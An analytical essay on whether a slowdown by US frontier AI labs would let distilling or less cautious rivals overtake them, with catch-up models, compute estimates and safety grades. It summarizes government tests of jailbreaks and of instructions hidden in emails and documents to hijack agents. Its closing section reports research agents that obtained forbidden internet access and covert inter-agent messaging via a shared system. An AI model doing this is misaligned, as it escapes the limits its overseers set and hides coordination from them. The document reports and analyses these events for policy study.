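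*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models managed it on 20 of the 41, on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 was still clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking, and it completed the network attack once in ten attempts.

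K3 had caught up in some kinds of programming but remained well behind in hacking. Scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up even there partly because the leaders were holding back their strongest models due to legal uncertainty over releases.

How much of K3 came from American models is disputed. Quartz (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using a covert platform to distill Anthropic's Fable model and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so copying it can hardly have shaped more than the last stages of training. Copying earlier American models could have contributed more.

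The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because developers can copy only the answers a model gives, and the public versions of American models often refuse to write attacks. But open-weight models are also about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, which no model refuses to discuss, and Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with hacking even when the copied answers contain little about it. A simpler explanation for both weaknesses is that open-weight models do worse on tests their developers did not prepare for.

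### The record of copying

The best-documented copying involves Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In February 2026, the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace accounts as Anthropic bans them.

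The MiniMax case shows how closely a follower can track a leader. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from the old one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Alibaba ran the largest, collecting more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, over nine times the total for all three companies in the earlier report. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and Alibaba then used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Better detection may account for part of the increase since February.

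Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls that the accusations help justify, so its word alone shouldn't be taken as proof. But Chinese sources also support the accusations. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train domestic ones.

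Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs. If the leaders stopped improving their models, followers could still use the existing ones in this way to speed up their own research, for as long as they had access to them.

### How much the copying is worth

A count of exchanges shows how eagerly followers copy, but little about how much their models improve. *Keeping up with the GPTs* is one of the few attempts to estimate that improvement. Ho starts by noting that in 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Developers with so little compute can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' output.

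Ho doubts that the first of these favors the followers, because testing new ideas takes compute and the leaders can pay for more of the best researchers. Copying methods helps followers, but the leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their work. Even a follower that understood a leader's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

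Training on the leaders' output looks more valuable. When DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Qwen model on the answers of its own reasoning model, R1, the Qwen model scored 62 percent on a hard science test, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. The smallest Qwen model trained this way scored only 34 percent, so a copy has to be reasonably large to be good. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1 in this way, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

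From these and a few similar cases, Ho weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it. If it narrowed the gap fourfold, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would perform as if it had two-fifths. Ho calls the evidence patchy. Some of it concerns savings in data and some concerns smaller models, and it isn't clear how either converts into compute.

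One comparison in Epoch's own data fits this guess. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, though it labels that estimate speculative. Copying, Moonshot's own improved methods and five months of general progress in the field could all have contributed to the difference, and the figures don't show how much each did.

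Soon after Kimi K3's release, Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, shared a still rougher estimate of how much different sources had contributed to the model. Mtslive thinks that if the estimate is roughly right, slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but adds that Leech may not be very confident in the numbers.

Ho's distinction between copying and inventing matters more for the reply than any of these numbers. Copying can bring a developer close to the frontier, which makes it easier to overtake the leader later. But the developer needs its own inventions to move past the frontier, because once it has matched the leader, it has nothing left to copy.

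So a slowdown would affect followers that copy the leaders only after a delay. A follower six months behind still has six months' worth of better models to learn from when the leaders slow down. It can keep up its pace for a while, and the gap narrows. As it gets close, it gains less from copying and has to rely on its own research and compute. Premise 1 is therefore strongest early in a slowdown and weakens as followers approach the front. Mtslive's hope that slower American models would slow everyone is more realistic for a long slowdown than for a short one.

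The leaders could bring that moment forward by keeping their best models off general sale. Anthropic reports no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. The leaders could also try to stop distillation, but the American industry is divided over this. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of July 24 in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and more than 200 other companies defended distillation as a widely used technique. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not, and three days after the letter Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

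A successful crackdown on distillation would slow the followers whatever the leaders did. But followers that could no longer copy the leaders would depend only on their own work, so a slowdown in the US would no longer slow them. The more effectively the US blocks distillation, the less it can slow its followers by slowing down itself.

### What followers do by themselves

Chinese developers have made advances of their own, and Ho gives two examples from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention compresses the working memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, which makes the model cheaper to run. Group relative policy optimization trains a model to reason by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so the developer doesn't need a second model to judge each one. According to mtslive, several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered have become central to the design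 of American models.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. That is good evidence of the models' quality, but they could still owe much of their ability to distillation.

Scaling01 places Kimi K3 alongside Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This strength could matter more over time, because researchers need such programs to test new ideas quickly, and K3 can help its developers do more with the chips they have.

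However, Ho notes that the biggest ideas of the past decade came from companies with a great deal of compute, mostly Google and OpenAI. These ideas include the basic design of modern language models and the training of models to reason. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months, some using much less compute. The followers did that work themselves, but they already knew it could be done. If the leaders had slowed down before o1, the followers might have taken far longer to try.

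Chinese companies are also moving to domestic chips. The food-delivery company Meituan says it no longer needs imported chips for the first and largest stage of training at frontier scale, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. The same newsletter's *The Co-Design* cites a Reuters report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has booked half the production of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip, and that Alibaba and Tencent have each ordered hundreds of thousands. Investors value the chip designer Cambricon at about a trillion yuan, though the newsletter says the company has barely shipped anything. Ho also sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the state may push harder for advanced AI.

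None of this investment depends on how fast American companies train their next models. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### The limit that compute sets

If copying stopped helping, Chinese developers would advance as fast as their own compute allowed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and what is known of the site's chips to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch found that Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

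Epoch AI expects the Horinger data center to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. It also found that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that forecast holds and the record keeps growing at this rate, Horinger will have around 3 percent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028. Chinese companies can also spread their work over several sites and rent chips abroad, so the capacity of one data center is a poor guide to the total they can use.

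Chip production is a better guide to what China could do alone, and the gap there is wider. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

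Chinese developers are closer to their American rivals than this suggests, largely because they use American chips too. Their future pace therefore depends heavily on US export policy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Exports on that scale could speed up Chinese AI more than a slowdown at American companies would slow it.

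The shortage of compute makes premise 1 less alarming, though not false, because a follower can keep its full pace and still be slow. A leader with ten times a follower's compute that moved half of it to safety work would still have five times the follower's compute for building better models. Parrack's case that the US has room to pace itself starts from that kind of advantage.

Compute may matter more as AI takes over more of AI research. Ho expects companies that can run many copies of the best models to pull further ahead, even if the compute gap stays the same. The July statement by AI company employees was specifically about pacing automated research, so the kind of slowdown they have in mind would give up some of the leaders' extra advantage from automation but leave their existing advantage in compute.

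### Rivals that don't need to copy

Everything so far concerns followers that are short of compute. If a single American company slows down, the first rivals to consider are the other American companies, which have both the chips and the ideas they need.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each had at the end of 2025, again in H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google had roughly 4 million in operation, and its lab DeepMind probably used slightly under half of them. Meta's AI lab probably had less than OpenAI. Epoch calls these estimates tentative, but even the smallest is several times the size of the Horinger site.

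Their models were close as well. In Epoch's index in May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's best publicly available model 156 and Meta's 155. The uncertainty in each score was larger than the differences between the four. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152. If any one of the four companies had stopped that month, at least one of the others would already have been at the same level.

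For these rivals, premise 1 is strong enough to support the reply, and it may even understate how they would respond. AI chips are scarce, and Epoch reports that the price of renting them rose about 30 percent in 2026. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. If Anthropic slowed down and gave up that capacity, xAI could use it or rent it to another competitor, and at least one rival would speed up. A company that wants to slow down alone can avoid this by keeping its chips and using them for safety research or for serving customers, though it would have to keep paying for them.

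So the evidence for premise 1 is strongest for the developers who matter least to the reply. The premise is nearly certain for American rivals, which most resemble the company that slowed. It is least certain for the Chinese and open-weight developers that the reply warns about, because they copy the leaders and have much less compute to continue on their own.

### What would settle the split

The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice with the same compute, once with output from the leaders' models in its training data and once without. The difference in capability would show how much distillation helps. Chinese companies could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Independent researchers could do it with smaller models, at several sizes, to see whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. The experiment would miss copied ideas, stolen secrets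 and help from AI assistants, so it would give a lower limit on how much followers benefit from the leaders.

Existing records would also help. Anthropic knows when it cut off each distillation campaign. If a follower's next model came later than expected, or was weak in the skills the follower had been copying, that would suggest the follower depended on copying. Bans that stopped the copying would be the most informative, but they seem to be rare. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second.

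Withheld models provide another test, since a follower that matches one on schedule without ever being able to query it has shown considerable independence. Scaling01's central forecasts have Moonshot and Z.ai reaching the level of Mythos Preview, a withheld model, in the last days of December 2026. But Anthropic has been selling Fable 5 since June, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, so followers may have been able to copy much of the ability from Fable 5. A clean test would need a capability that a leader had demonstrated but never sold in any form, and a record of how long others took to reproduce it.

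## Who leads and how far the less cautious get

The reply's second premise is that followers overtake the leaders when the leaders slow down. The ratchet objection is about how capable the less cautious developers become, and when. Both can be right about the same slowdown, because a follower can take the lead and still be less capable than it would have been if the leaders had raced and stayed ahead.

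### A model of the chase

A small model with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Let *L* be the leader's capability and *F* the follower's. One unit is what the leader now gains in a month, so at full speed the leader gains 12 units a year. The follower gains

*g* + *k*(*L* − *F*)

units a year. Here *g* is the follower's own pace, and *k* is how strongly it draws on the leader, by distillation or in other ways. The wider the gap, the more there is to copy. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same rule to study agreements to pause AI.

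If the leader moves at a constant speed *v*, the gap drifts toward (*v* − *g*)/*k* units, the distance at which the follower gains exactly as much as the leader. The leader starts six units ahead. Assuming that this gap is steady at full speed fixes *k* for two kinds of follower:

- The dependent follower has *g* = 4 and *k* = 1.33, so a third of its progress is its own work.
- The independent follower has *g* = 8 and *k* = 0.67, so two-thirds of its progress is its own work.

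As long as the leader stays at full speed, both followers gain 12 units a year and stay six months behind, so the size of a real developer's lag doesn't show which kind of follower it is. The two behave differently only when the leader slows. A follower that has overtaken the leader has nobody left to copy and moves at *g* alone.

Suppose, finally, that AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe at level 30, the danger level.

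| Follower | Leader's speed (units a year) | Follower overtakes after | Follower's level after 3 years | First to reach level 30 | Follower reaches level 30 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 12 | Never | 36 | Leader, after 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Dependent | 6 | Never | 22 | Leader, after 4.0 years | 4.25 years |
| Independent | 6 | 1.65 years | 27 | Follower, after 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
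| Dependent | 0 | 0.8 years | 15 | Follower, after 6.8 years | 6.8 years |

The dependent follower never catches a leader that halves its speed, but the gap shrinks from six units to about 1.5. The leader takes three months to gain those 1.5 units at its lower speed, so its lead in months only halves. If the leader stops completely at the outset, the dependent follower needs ten months to catch up. If it stops after the gap has shrunk, the follower needs less than four.

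The independent follower overtakes the half-speed leader after about 20 months and reaches the danger level first. In terms of who leads, this is a defeat for caution, as a supporter of the reply would say. But the follower reaches level 30 eleven months later than it would have if it had trailed a full-speed leader.

When the leader stops altogether, even the dependent follower overtakes it in less than a year. The follower then advances only 4 units a year and doesn't reach the danger level until almost the end of the seventh year. Of the three slowdowns, this is the one in which the leader loses its lead soonest and the less cautious developer ends up furthest behind where it would have been.

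### When followers overtake

Gan proves that, under this rule, a follower overtakes only if the leader stays slower than the follower's own research for long enough. Premise 2 therefore depends mainly on how those two speeds compare, and the gap in months only affects how long overtaking takes. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware in November, puts China's lag higher, at up to nine months. Starting from a steady gap of nine units instead of six makes each overtaking time in the table 50% longer but doesn't change which leaders are overtaken.

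Compute gives only a rough idea of how fast real followers would move on their own. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. The Chinese company would then advance 6.3 units a year on its own, between the two kinds of follower in the table, and would overtake a half-speed leader after about three years. In this estimate, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same holds for whole countries, the American advantage of nine to one in compute makes US research three times as fast, and China moves at 4 units a year, the same pace as the dependent follower.

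If a follower's progress depends entirely on the leader's, as mtslive hopes, a leader that slows to half speed keeps its six-month lead indefinitely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks real followers are closer to that case than to the independent one. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because copying yields less as the gap closes. Gan calculated from these figures that a follower that needs 12 months to close a six-month gap must have been getting about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. The share is 58 percent if the gap is eight months and 94 percent if it is four. These shares depend on the group's judgment of how long catching up would take, so they aren't independent evidence of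 how much China copies.

Actual proposals are also milder than halving the frontier's speed for years. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies may spend on improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive, AI-driven progress by about a year. In the model, a leader that takes a year longer to reach level 30 moves at 8 units a year. When it gets there, it is more than four months ahead of the dependent follower and about one month ahead of the independent one, though a one-month lead is small enough to disappear if the estimates are slightly wrong.

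### Slowing early or late

In the table, the leader keeps one speed throughout. AI Futures Project points out that the US could speed up again if China came close to winning. Speeding up again helps even against the independent follower. Suppose the leader runs at half speed for 18 months, until the follower has almost caught up, and then returns to full speed. It reaches the danger level after 2.75 years, nine months later than if it had raced the whole way, and by then its lead has recovered to four months.

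If the leader works at full speed first and at half speed for the *last* 18 months, it also arrives after 2.75 years, but with the follower only two weeks behind. The same nine months of delay shrink the lead far more when they come at the end, because the leader has no time to rebuild it.

Gan found a more serious version of this problem in a fuller model, in which AI speeds up research and each developer's risk depends on its capability and its safety knowledge. One policy he tried slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high. For the leader alone, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a racing follower in the model, it raises the overall chance from 80 to 97 percent, even though the leader stays in front throughout. The policy slows the leader mostly near the end, when a month at the frontier is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to nearly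 catch up at a high level of capability.

AI Futures Project would still rather do most of the slowing late in the process, because more capable models can do more of the safety research and going too fast is more dangerous then. The group acknowledges one reason to slow down at lower capability levels, which is that rivals have less to steal or distill. So a leader could do its most useful safety work in the same months when losing ground to rivals would be most harmful.

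### How far the less cautious get

In the model, slowing the leader never makes the follower more capable on any date. A lower *L* gives the follower less to copy, and nothing else in the rule changes. A follower with *k* at zero copies nothing, so it advances at the same rate whatever the leader does. For every other follower, the ratchet objection is right about the direction of the effect.

The size of the effect depends on the follower. With the leader at half speed, after three years the dependent follower is at level 22 instead of 36, and the independent follower is at 27 instead of 36. Stopping altogether helps much less against the independent follower, because once a follower is in front, the former leader can't hold it back by slowing further. The independent follower overtakes the stopped leader after seven months, is at level 25 after three years, and reaches the danger level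 only about two months later than if the leader had kept going at half speed.

### Whether time or a lead protects better

A slowdown that makes the leading developers lose their lead can still be worthwhile if people use the extra time to make dangerous AI safer, but not if safety depends mostly on a careful developer building such AI first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the clearest case for giving safety work more time. It models two competing firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate as alignment research and institutions improve. The risk of disaster in the model depends only on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold, regardless of which firm it is, so a lead provides no protection.

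Suppose the danger level rises in this way, starting at 18 and gaining 6 units a year. A leader at full speed still crosses it after two years, at level 30, while a leader at half speed never does. The independent follower overtakes the half-speed leader after 20 months but doesn't cross the danger level until well into the eighth year. If safety improves steadily with time, slowing down delays the crossing by more than five years, even when it puts the less cautious developer in front.

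The weak point is the assumption that both firms have the same threshold. The reply's supporters doubt that a careless developer would adopt the safety methods that others had developed in the meantime. If it adopted none, its danger level would stay at 18, and it would reach that level after 1.9 years, only about five months later than if the leader had raced.

A lead protects people only if the first developer to reach the danger level can do something about the developers behind it. Gan compares two assumptions. Under the first, the danger ends as soon as either country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human experts, for instance because the winner can defend everyone against the other country's systems. Under the second, both countries run the full risk no matter which finishes first. The percentages below assume a 75 percent risk for a single developer at full speed, so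 only the comparisons between them are informative.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries run the full risk |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

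The 0.85 percent share is about the smallest that keeps the leader in front until the end. If the first arrival ends the danger, going that slowly is a mistake, because 64 of the 67 percentage points come from the follower's systems. The leader does better by slowing down for a while and then finishing first. If the first arrival does not end the danger, the slowest of the four options is best, because it holds the follower back longest and gives it more time to learn about safety.

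The simpler model gives the same result. If the leader races, it reaches the danger level after two years, and the careless follower reaches it after two and a half. With a half-speed leader and an independent follower, the follower arrives after 3.4 years and the leader after four. Both arrive later, so slowing is better however careless the follower is, unless a racing leader would use its six-month lead to protect people from the follower's system.

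If the first arrival does end the danger, whether slowing helps depends on how careless the follower is. Suppose two more years of preparation halve the risk that the first developer at level 30 causes a disaster. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower is independent, the first arrival comes 1.4 years later. With equally careful developers, this delay cuts the risk by almost 40 percent, so slowing is worthwhile unless the follower is more than 1.6 times as likely to cause a disaster as the leader would be in the same year. If the leader stops and the follower is dependent, the first arrival comes almost five years later, and the follower would have to be more than five times as dangerous to cancel the benefit.

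The reply is therefore stronger than the ratchet objection when followers are largely independent of the leader, much more dangerous than the leader, and unable to do harm once the leader has won the race. The objection is stronger if followers depend on the leader or can still cause a catastrophe after losing.

How quickly risk falls with time matters in every case. In an example from AI Futures Project, a well-run slowdown that keeps the US ahead of China lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US continue as slowly as it could without losing. He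 accepts the reply as a limit on how slowly to go, but not as a reason to go at full speed.

### What the model leaves out

The follower in the model never changes its effort, but a real one might invest more if it saw a chance to win. Fudenberg and Koh mention earlier models of research races in which firms that fall far behind become discouraged, and others in which they overtake the leader. A narrowing gap could encourage a Chinese company's investors or persuade the Chinese government to pool the country's chips. Leaving this out may make slowing look safer than it is, so including it could strengthen the objection to slowing.

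The dependent follower, though, would have to raise its own pace from 4 to about 11 units a year to reach level 36 after three years with the leader at half speed. If speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, that takes about eight times the compute. The independent follower needs only about twice as much. A leader that slows down against a nearly independent rival could therefore easily provoke enough investment to cancel the whole benefit of slowing down.

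A follower may also invest less. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it wants AI to be safe too. Fudenberg and Koh show that self-interest can have the same effect. In their model, when the risk of disaster is high enough, a follower races until it catches up and then stops alongside the leader, because a disaster would end its profits too. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

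The model also omits theft, which counts against the reply. Copying in the model is gradual, but a follower that steals a leader's weights reaches the leader's level at once. A theft after two years would put the follower at level 30 if the leader had raced, and at level 18 if the leader had gone at half speed. AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI right after they build it. The group thinks slowing down while improving security might even leave the US with a larger lead at that stage. This depends on the security improvements, because slowing down doesn't by itself make a company's weights harder to steal.

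Holding models back doesn't solve the problem either. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) points out that thieves can also take a company's ideas for better algorithms and use them even if the company never builds the dangerous model.

Third, the simple model omits that AI speeds up the research of the company that builds it. In Gan's fuller model, research at the end of the transition is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. At full speed the transition takes 18 months, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three. A developer six months behind on the same path would have made less than a third of that gain when the leader finished. Each month of lead therefore matters much more than in the simple model, which supports the reply, particularly as an objection to slowing near the end.

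There are signs that this has begun. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), notes that no Chinese model is among the top ten in the latest index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. He suspects that the leading developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the previous version of the index, and part of its drop comes from tests added in October that are harder and less public.

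But better models also speed up followers, who use AI in their research too. In Gan's model, two developers with equally capable AI get the same boost from it, and any difference in their speed comes from compute. If slowing the leader leaves followers with weaker models, it also slows the followers, whose pace the simple model holds fixed. Acceleration therefore strengthens the reply most when the leaders keep their best models to themselves, because followers who can download, distill or steal a model soon after it appears get much of the speedup too.

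## Whether the followers are less cautious and how much it matters

The reply's third premise holds only if the developers who would take over are less careful than the ones who slowed down, and if the difference changes the outcome. Caution covers several things: preventing people from misusing the models, keeping the models themselves under the developer's control, and keeping the weights private so that the developer can still correct mistakes in the first two. A developer may do well at one and badly at another, so the first condition is not obvious, though people who make the reply often treat it as if it were.

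### How the developers score

Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until June 3. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

The table gives the overall grade and the grades for two of the six areas. "Current harms" includes safety benchmarks, safeguards and past incidents. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping advanced AI under control.

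| Developer | Based in | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The reply is right that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score better than every Chinese developer. But two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored better than Meta on current harms and better than xAI overall. Meta's best model was nearly level with Anthropic's in May, so if Anthropic alone slowed down, a less careful American company could take the lead.

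The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The five developers that answered the institute's survey ranked above the four that didn't, and the institute says it has trouble distinguishing poor practice from poor transparency. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3 and is one of the followers closest to the frontier.

### Safeguards against misuse

Government tests give a more direct comparison of how easily people can misuse the models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US center CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software, with no malicious purpose stated, and it refused none of them. GLM-5.2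 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The same assessment tested whether attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed for each model, but not as long as the American models. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to this kind of hijacking than American models. GLM-5.2's results show that a Chinese open-weight model can come fairly close to American ones on security, but they don't measure an improvement since 2025, because Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies.

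Kimi K3 did worse on misuse. UK AISI and CAISI report that its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. To measure skill, they tested the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so the assessment doesn't show how often the public versions of those models would have refused the same tasks.

The GLM-5.2 comparison has the opposite problem. CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, including separate programs that watch for dangerous requests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might add to its service. This fairly represents what a criminal would face, since a criminal can also download the model, but it is a less fair measure of how careful Z.ai is. Much of the gap in misuse safeguards may come from the decision to publish the weights.

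### What publishing the weights changes

A company that sells access to a model can respond to problems after release by adding a filter, banning an account, or withdrawing the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so tests before release are the last chance to catch a problem in an open-weight model.

Suppose that two equally careful developers release models, one closed and one open. Each developer's tests catch 90 percent of serious flaws, and users find the rest within three months. The developer of the closed model can then fix it, so the public is exposed to the remaining flaws for about three months. With the open model, the exposure lasts for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

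Z.ai ran into this problem in August with *GLM-5.3*, whose model card acknowledges that its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. It then published them under a license that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. Two weeks gives security partners time to find some of the flaws that attackers would look for, but once the weights are published, Z.ai has no more control over GLM-5.3 than it would have had without the delay.

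Developers who publish their weights may still care about risk. Tech Policy Press infers that Chinese officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and points out that China gains when people around the world build on its models. The China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, regardless of who made the model. That should reassure a company that worries about its data going to China, but it doesn't help against an attacker who runs the model on their own server.

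Followers may stop publishing their best models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favored open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models to balance their benefits against their risks. A Chinese company that took the lead would have a more valuable model and might keep it closed to protect it. But if several followers were near the frontier, a near-frontier model would be openly available even if only one of them published.

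### Care about losing control

The leaders' advantage is smaller on the risk that worries them most, that people lose control of AI. The panel called even the leaders' more constructive efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate." The best grade in that category was a D+, and six of the nine developers failed.

None of the three Chinese companies in the index had published a full framework for managing severe risks. The reviewers said that leaving such risks to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity." However, China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments coordinated by an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments. It adds that none of the Chinese companies that made safety promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance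 was also patchy among companies from other countries.

Regulations from 2023 also require Chinese developers to register many generative AI services with the authorities and complete a security assessment before offering them to the public. These checks deal largely with forbidden content, so a model that passes them could still be hard to control.

The Chinese government has begun to pay more attention to the risk of losing control of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a national AI safety framework that a standards committee and the country's cyber emergency center produced with help from leading laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, covered a third version of the framework and reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control. In May, Concordia had found through its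 own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect the regulations they work under, and only to a small degree their own leadership on safety. If so, their caution depends heavily on the Chinese government. The government could make every Chinese developer more careful at once, which no single American company can do for its competitors.

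### The leaders' own record

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It hadn't enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but some agents found ways to get both, using a shared system as a message board. One team noticed signs of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its significance, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

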